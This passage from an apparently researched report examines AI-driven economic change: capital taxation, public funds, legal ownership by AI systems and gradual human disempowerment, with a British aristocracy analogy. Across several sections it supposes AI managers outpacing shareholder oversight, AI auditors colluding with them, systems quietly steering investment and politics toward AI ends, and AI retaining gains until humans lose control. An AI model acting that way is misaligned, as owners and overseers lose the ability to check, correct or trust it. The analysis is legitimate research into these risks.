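If production follows the industrial formula K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), machines do not wear out, and savers require a return of 4% a year after tax, a 25% tax on capital income means machines have to earn 5.3% before tax. Machines earn that much only if there are fewer of them, so the capital stock shrinks by 35%.

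| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 86.6 |
| Wages | 66.7 | 57.7 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 7.2 |

Workers end up worse off even if they receive all the revenue, because 57.7 plus 7.2 is less than 66.7.

This is a good argument against taxing capital heavily while machines still need workers, but it is much weaker once machines no longer need them. In the economy of self-replicating machines, having fewer machines slows growth but doesn't lower wages. People would also keep saving, because a machine there earns 45% a year after wear, and a 25% tax on its output leaves 32.5%, far above the 3–5% that Albrecht suggests savers need.

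Albrecht also doubts that the economy will ever reach that stage. He argues that labour's share falls to zero only if workers become worthless or capital accumulates for ever, and he calls this a "knife-edge" case. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, so it might lose 30% of its value a year. If 30% of the machines in the earlier example actually disappeared each year, owners would have to save 60% of what the machines produced to keep the same number.

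But obsolescence differs from wear, because a chip that loses value when a better one comes out still computes as fast as before, and next year the same money buys more computing. Labour's share also falls towards zero for any elasticity of substitution above one, provided machines are productive enough to keep funding their own expansion. The term "knife-edge" is therefore misleading, since it suggests that a tiny change in the assumptions would reverse the result.

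Albrecht's argument is therefore strongest during the transition, which could last decades. Taxing capital heavily then could lower wages, but waiting until labour no longer mattered would give owners of capital time to become powerful enough to block the tax.

A tax on consumption avoids some of this conflict. In the example, owners consume 60% of output and reinvest 40%. If the government moves 25 points of that consumption to everyone else, the owners consume 35% and still reinvest 40%, so growth stays at 15% and no untaxed rival grows faster. But owners who reinvested everything would pay no tax and would control more of the economy every year, so the tax protects other people's living standards much better than their influence.

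### Public funds and shares for everyone

A government can also avoid slowing growth by investing part of its revenue. If a public fund receives the 25% tax and saves 40% of it, as private owners do, total saving is unchanged and the economy still grows by 15% a year. People receive the other 60% of the revenue, which is 15% of output.

The payout rule matters more than the size of the fund. Suppose a fund owns 20% of all machines. If it replaces worn-out machines and pays out the rest of its profits, it never grows, and its share of the economy falls to about 1.5% after 20 years. If it instead pays out 60% of what its machines produce and reinvests the rest, it keeps its 20% share indefinitely. Payments under the second rule start a third lower than under the first but overtake them after three years.

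A public fund puts a great deal of money under politicians' control. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could vote out the politicians responsible, but people in a rentier state without elections would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill.

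Giving people shares of their own avoids this problem, but they can then sell the shares and be left without capital. In 1992 Russia began to give almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash or didn't know what the vouchers were worth, and a small group of investors ended up with much of Russian industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, since anyone who spent it all could never earn it back. They also favour grants to people who inherit little and rules that encourage private companies to sell shares to the public.

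Preventing outright poverty would cost very little if growth were fast enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. If that wealth doubled 16 times, the gift would be worth about $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about 80 years at 15% annual growth, or 16 years if wealth doubled every year. The calculation measures wealth by how well it can meet human needs, so it assumes that food and housing stay affordable. It also relies on owners choosing to give, which is a weaker protection than a right to be paid.

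### Whether voters could insist

All of these policies need a government that answers to its people. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value, because the ability to destroy is also a source of power. Advanced technology may give many people the means to do serious damage. Trammell and Patel hope institutions could turn some of that power into a say over laws and resources, without anyone having to cause that damage.

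A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, gives two reasons to doubt this. First, a biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Second, if ordinary people could do that much damage, the state would have a reason to watch them more closely or to want fewer of them. The objection is convincing, because a threat that mostly endangers other citizens is a poor substitute for a strike, which costs the rulers money and harms few bystanders.

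### Managers that owners cannot check

Even people who kept all their shares might lose control of what they owned. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that shareholders already have little power over managers, who know the business better and care more about it than somebody with a small stake in each of 500 companies. Shareholders would have even less power over AI managers, which could work faster than any shareholder could follow, in industries few people understood.

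The pension fund trustees from the beginning of the report don't need to understand every decision in their bicycle factory. They can look at the profits, hire auditors, compare the factory with its rivals and replace the managers. These methods work because the trustees can find somebody competent whose interests differ from the managers'. If only AI can understand the accounts, the trustees need an AI auditor that doesn't share the AI manager's faults or cooperate with it, so a copy of the same model would be a poor choice.

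Trustees can also check the factory's profits more easily than the purposes it serves. They would soon notice if the pensions stopped arriving, but they might not notice that the factory had spent years influencing local politics, or that most of its investment now went into projects useful only to other AI systems.

Millidge also expects ownership to pass gradually to AI systems. New kinds of capital will appear that today's investors don't hold, and no index fund covers every start-up. People will misjudge what new AI businesses are worth, so some of the gains will go to the AI systems that run them. Those systems could reinvest their gains, and human owners would then hold a shrinking share of the economy even as they grew richer.

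How fast people's share of capital falls depends on how much of their new wealth goes to AI systems. Suppose people start with all the capital, everything grows by 15% a year, and a fixed fraction of each year's increase in human wealth goes to AI systems that keep and reinvest it. People's share falls to half after about 530 years if the fraction is 1%, 53 years if it is 10%, and ten years if it is 50%. Millidge thinks that existing owners capture less than half of the value in a period of rapid change. But so far the rest has gone to other people, such as the founders of new companies, and it would go to AI systems instead only if they could keep what they gain.

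### What the law lets AI systems own

AI systems currently have no legal personality in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so they can't own a house or sue somebody for a debt. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every company director must be human.

AI systems could still control assets that they don't own, for example if a human director approves whatever the software recommends. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American founder could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. A program can spend cryptocurrency without any such arrangement if it has the password to the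 account.

Legislators could also change the rules deliberately. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents the right to own themselves and make contracts, as an alternative to controlling them ever more tightly. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a future in which people and AI systems share power peacefully and both benefit. Such an arrangement might well reduce conflict. But if AI systems could own property and saved more than people did, they would have the patient savers' advantage, and an equal partnership would soon become unequal.

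Millidge wants to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human direction. He observes that companies have little reason to build such systems, since they earn more from AI that works for them than from AI that works for itself. This makes the ban on AI systems owning property one of the easier protections to keep. A more likely failure is that people remain the legal owners of everything while software makes all the decisions.

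### Britain's landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical example is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and ran the government. They seemed ideally placed to own the new economy, but within about two centuries they had become a minor force.

In Britain the decline was slow. Landowners' share of national income fell by more than half between 1770 and 1860, according to the Crafts estimates described earlier, but their property and political power lasted much longer. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and aristocrats still filled most cabinets. Then cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Parliament introduced a tax on inherited estates in 1894, with a top rate of 8%, and raised the top rate to 40% by 1919. In 1911, after the House of Lords had rejected a budget with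 new taxes on land, the elected government removed the Lords' veto over most laws.

Landowners did much better if their capital happened to be what the new economy needed. The Grosvenor family's fields outside London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. Other landowners had coal under their estates.

The case only partly supports Millidge. Landowners lost their share of income to new industries, which fits his argument, but they lost much of their remaining wealth and power to voters and tax collectors. An aristocrat in 1900 faced a growing majority of landless voters. Human owners in an AI-driven economy would face nothing similar unless AI systems gained political power.

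Landowners also failed to act together. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that the aristocracy was not a single class with one interest, and that resisting industry might have preserved its position for only a few more decades. In 1846 a Parliament full of landowners voted to remove the import duties that kept grain prices high. Humanity would find it even harder to act together, since some people would gain a great deal from each step that weakened the rest.

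Most aristocratic families stayed comfortable, so they suffered relative rather than absolute disempowerment. They still had votes, courts that protected their property, and industrialists who wanted to marry into their families. People who lost their influence to AI might not have all of these.

### Whether people could reverse the loss

Britain's aristocrats never regained their position, but other groups have recovered power after losing it. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people would be unable to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for showing that disempowerment is permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence and must never again have a realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough.

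Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how human influence might decline, but they say much less about when the decline becomes irreversible. They list finding such tipping points as a task for future research, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that these points are hard to find partly because humanity has no central authority that could notice it was losing control, and because the loss could build up from many small decisions to delegate, each sensible for the person who made it.

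Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. He says they describe pressures that strengthen one another but few that oppose them. He expects strikes, protests and possibly violence, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could change the course of its development before it arrives. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

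The charge that gradual accounts treat technology as destiny is only partly fair. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit rejects complete technological determinism and argues that a better-coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. His paper also discusses revolt, though mainly to explain why AI-equipped security forces might defeat it. But Jedlička is right that the paper gives little space to successful resistance, which appears in every earlier section of this history.

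Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. Differences between countries help only if the places that keep people in charge can survive beside those that don't. The untaxed rival that doubles in relative size every 16 years threatens this variety.

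It is easier to test whether people can reverse a particular delegation than whether they can reverse humanity's whole position. The pension fund's trustees could dismiss their AI manager for a month every few years and run the factory with a rival system or with people. If production continued, they would know they could still take back control. If it stopped because nobody else understood the suppliers, the machines or the accounts, they would learn that their legal right to dismiss the manager no longer gave them much control.
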